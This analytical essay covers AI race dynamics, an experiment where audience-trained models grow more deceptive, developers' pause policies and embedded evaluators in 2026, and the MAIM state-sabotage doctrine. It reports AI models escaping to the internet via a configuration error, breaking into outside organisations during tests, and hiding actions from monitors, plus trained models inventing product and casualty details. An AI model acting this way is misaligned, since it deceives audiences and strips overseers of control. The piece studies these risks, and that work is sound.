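In this model, more teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, information can also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is known, the leader can see how far ahead it is, and it takes only as many precautions as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. Its safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, so with an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead would be only 30% safe.

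Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, build trust and agree on common aims. In 2015, Sam Altman and Elon Musk wanted nearly the opposite, with many AIs held by many people.

Extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team will rarely beat four others. But real developers know a good deal about each other, because AI companies publish their test results and outside bodies such as AISI compare their models. If every team's capability is known, the same change raises the risk from about 10% to 22%.

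The percentages come from invented inputs, so only their direction means much, and even that depends on the model's assumptions, including that safety always slows development. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, a reader objected that developers need some kinds of safety to make a system work, and suggested adding a government regulator. Both changes would probably make the modeled race safer. A fine for recklessness, for example, would reduce the value of winning recklessly.

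The model's most important assumption is that there is only one winner. If several developers reach similar abilities within months of each other, as they did in 2026, each loses less by coming second and has less reason to take risks. But every developer's precautions then matter, because each developer adds to the chance of a disaster. The model also leaves out malicious actors, who gain another place to steal from whenever a new developer reaches the frontier.

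### Models that learn to win an audience

Competition can also affect how AI systems behave. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to appeal to an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 products, candidates or articles and tested them on a different 1,024.

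Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters. Each character read two messages, commented on them and picked one. In the simpler training method, the models learned to imitate the message most characters preferred. In the other method, *text feedback*, they also learned to predict the characters' comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms.

The table gives the results for text feedback. A 50% win rate would mean the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the original model's.

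| Task and harm | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's harmful messages | Llama's win rate | Llama's harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misleading claims | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
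| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten harms became more common, although the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

El and Zou's summary makes these effects sound bigger than they are. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, but leaves out that Llama's disinformation fell. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods.

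The training did make Llama's sales pitches, at least, more persuasive. People preferred them to the model's pitches from before the training in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Qwen's sales pitches became 40% more likely to mislead but won hardly any more customers, so some of the dishonesty may come from the training itself rather than from anything the audience rewarded.

Still, the danger is easy to understand, because audiences reward what they can see and often can't tell when a claim is false. A hospital choosing between two defensive AI products can easily compare how many serious flaws each reports, but would find it much harder to tell how many of those reports are wrong, so the product that exaggerates may sell better. The experiment is weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, since it used small models doing marketing.

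### What developers did in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

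The Edge Singapore reported that Anthropic would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches what the racing model predicts for a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities. Under this policy, Anthropic has the least reason to pause when the race is closest.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote already let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level of capability. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as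 an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an advocate of the change, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Developers copy each other's precautions too. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023, and California, New York and the European Union built on them when they wrote their laws. Anthropic's new policy also commits it to make a serious effort to match any competitor whose protections are more effective, if the cost is similar. If every developer made that promise and kept it, competition would strengthen protections.

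Developers also paused some training after security incidents. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August after its models broke into outside organisations during tests.

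These pauses suggest that competition doesn't make restraint impossible. But they were short, and each followed an incident that embarrassed the company. A developer that stops for a few weeks to repair a known fault might not stop for months over a danger that hasn't caused harm yet. Outsiders also can't be sure that the repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, but they had not verified OpenAI's fix.

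Better inspection could make longer pauses easier, because a company that slows down wants to know that its rivals have too. In September, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea and promised employee-like access at OpenAI too, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

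Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic's staff can share almost anything with them except users' data, legal matters and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can ask METR to redact a few predefined kinds of information but cannot forbid it to publish.

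OpenAI's version came a month later and gave evaluators less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

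Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

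The programme also came after an argument over how freely staff could talk to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed Balesni's claim that its staff were afraid to speak. The evidence published so far doesn't show who is right, but evaluators learn less from staff who think they might be fired for talking to them.

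Anthropic's arrangement has critics as well. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but unlike a bank regulator, METR cannot force changes and can only report what it finds. Anthropic also pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

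Competition got OpenAI to match Anthropic's promise within days, but OpenAI's programme falls well short of Anthropic's. OpenAI also faced other pressures. Both companies had signed a White House accord that called for outside evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control.

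A law could set the same terms of access for every developer, so that no company would lose ground by being more open than its rivals. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide whether each frontier developer's safety case is good enough. Williams and Freund reply that a company that blames a collective problem for its weaker promises should campaign harder for regulation.

### Threats of sabotage between states

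No one regulates governments the way governments regulate companies. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war. This attitude would be an enmity above 1 in the racing model, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who think this way might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

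*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will restrain one another through *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seems close to AI that would let it dominate the world, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of that AI or loses it, so they have a strong reason to disable the project. A government that expects this has less reason to start such a project, since rivals would probably disable it before it succeeded.

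The sabotage could escalate. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly tamper with the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the datacentre's cooling or power supply, and in the extreme case fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles will probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a country could protect itself by putting its datacentres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and spies and hackers could still get in.

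They believe this standoff already exists between the leading powers, but that it needs maintenance to stay stable:

- Each side has to know that the others are willing to sabotage it, and which actions they would regard as an escalation.
- Governments have to be able to tell a bid for dominance from a datacentre that runs ordinary services. They could use spies or agreed inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine the code on site and report only whether the project follows the rules.
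- No country should try to make its datacentres invulnerable, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.
- Large datacentres should be far from cities.
- Advanced chips should stay out of the hands of extremists and reckless regimes, who may not respond rationally to threats.

Detection may be the weakest part. A government that values dominance at ten times the cost of its AI project would go ahead unless sabotage had more than a 90% chance of stopping it. If its rivals have a 95% chance at each step of noticing in time, deciding to act and succeeding, their combined chance of stopping the project is only 86%. Threats against things other than the AI project could provide the remaining deterrence, but they would also put more at risk.

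Detection will also get harder as the computing power needed for a given AI falls, because there will be less to see. The strategy also partly undermines itself, because Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to secure their models against theft by terrorists, and better security would also keep out the foreign spies and saboteurs on whom the standoff depends.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on escalation. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an unmistakable attack. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a government has to attack first, based on its judgement of how close a rival's research is to success. If that judgement is wrong, it has attacked a nuclear power's property over an ordinary software project. Secret sabotage is less provocative, but training often goes wrong by itself, so the victim may never realise that anyone interfered and may try again.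 Tampering could also leave a model working but less controllable, which would bring about the danger it was meant to prevent.

Even a stable standoff would not deter a terrorist group or a lone individual, because they have no large datacentre to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, which is why they add nonproliferation to their plan. A standoff could delay such people's access to the most advanced capabilities by slowing the projects that develop them. But governments that want to be able to disable each other's datacentres also have a reason to keep software flaws secret, which could leave a hospital running the same software exposed to attack.
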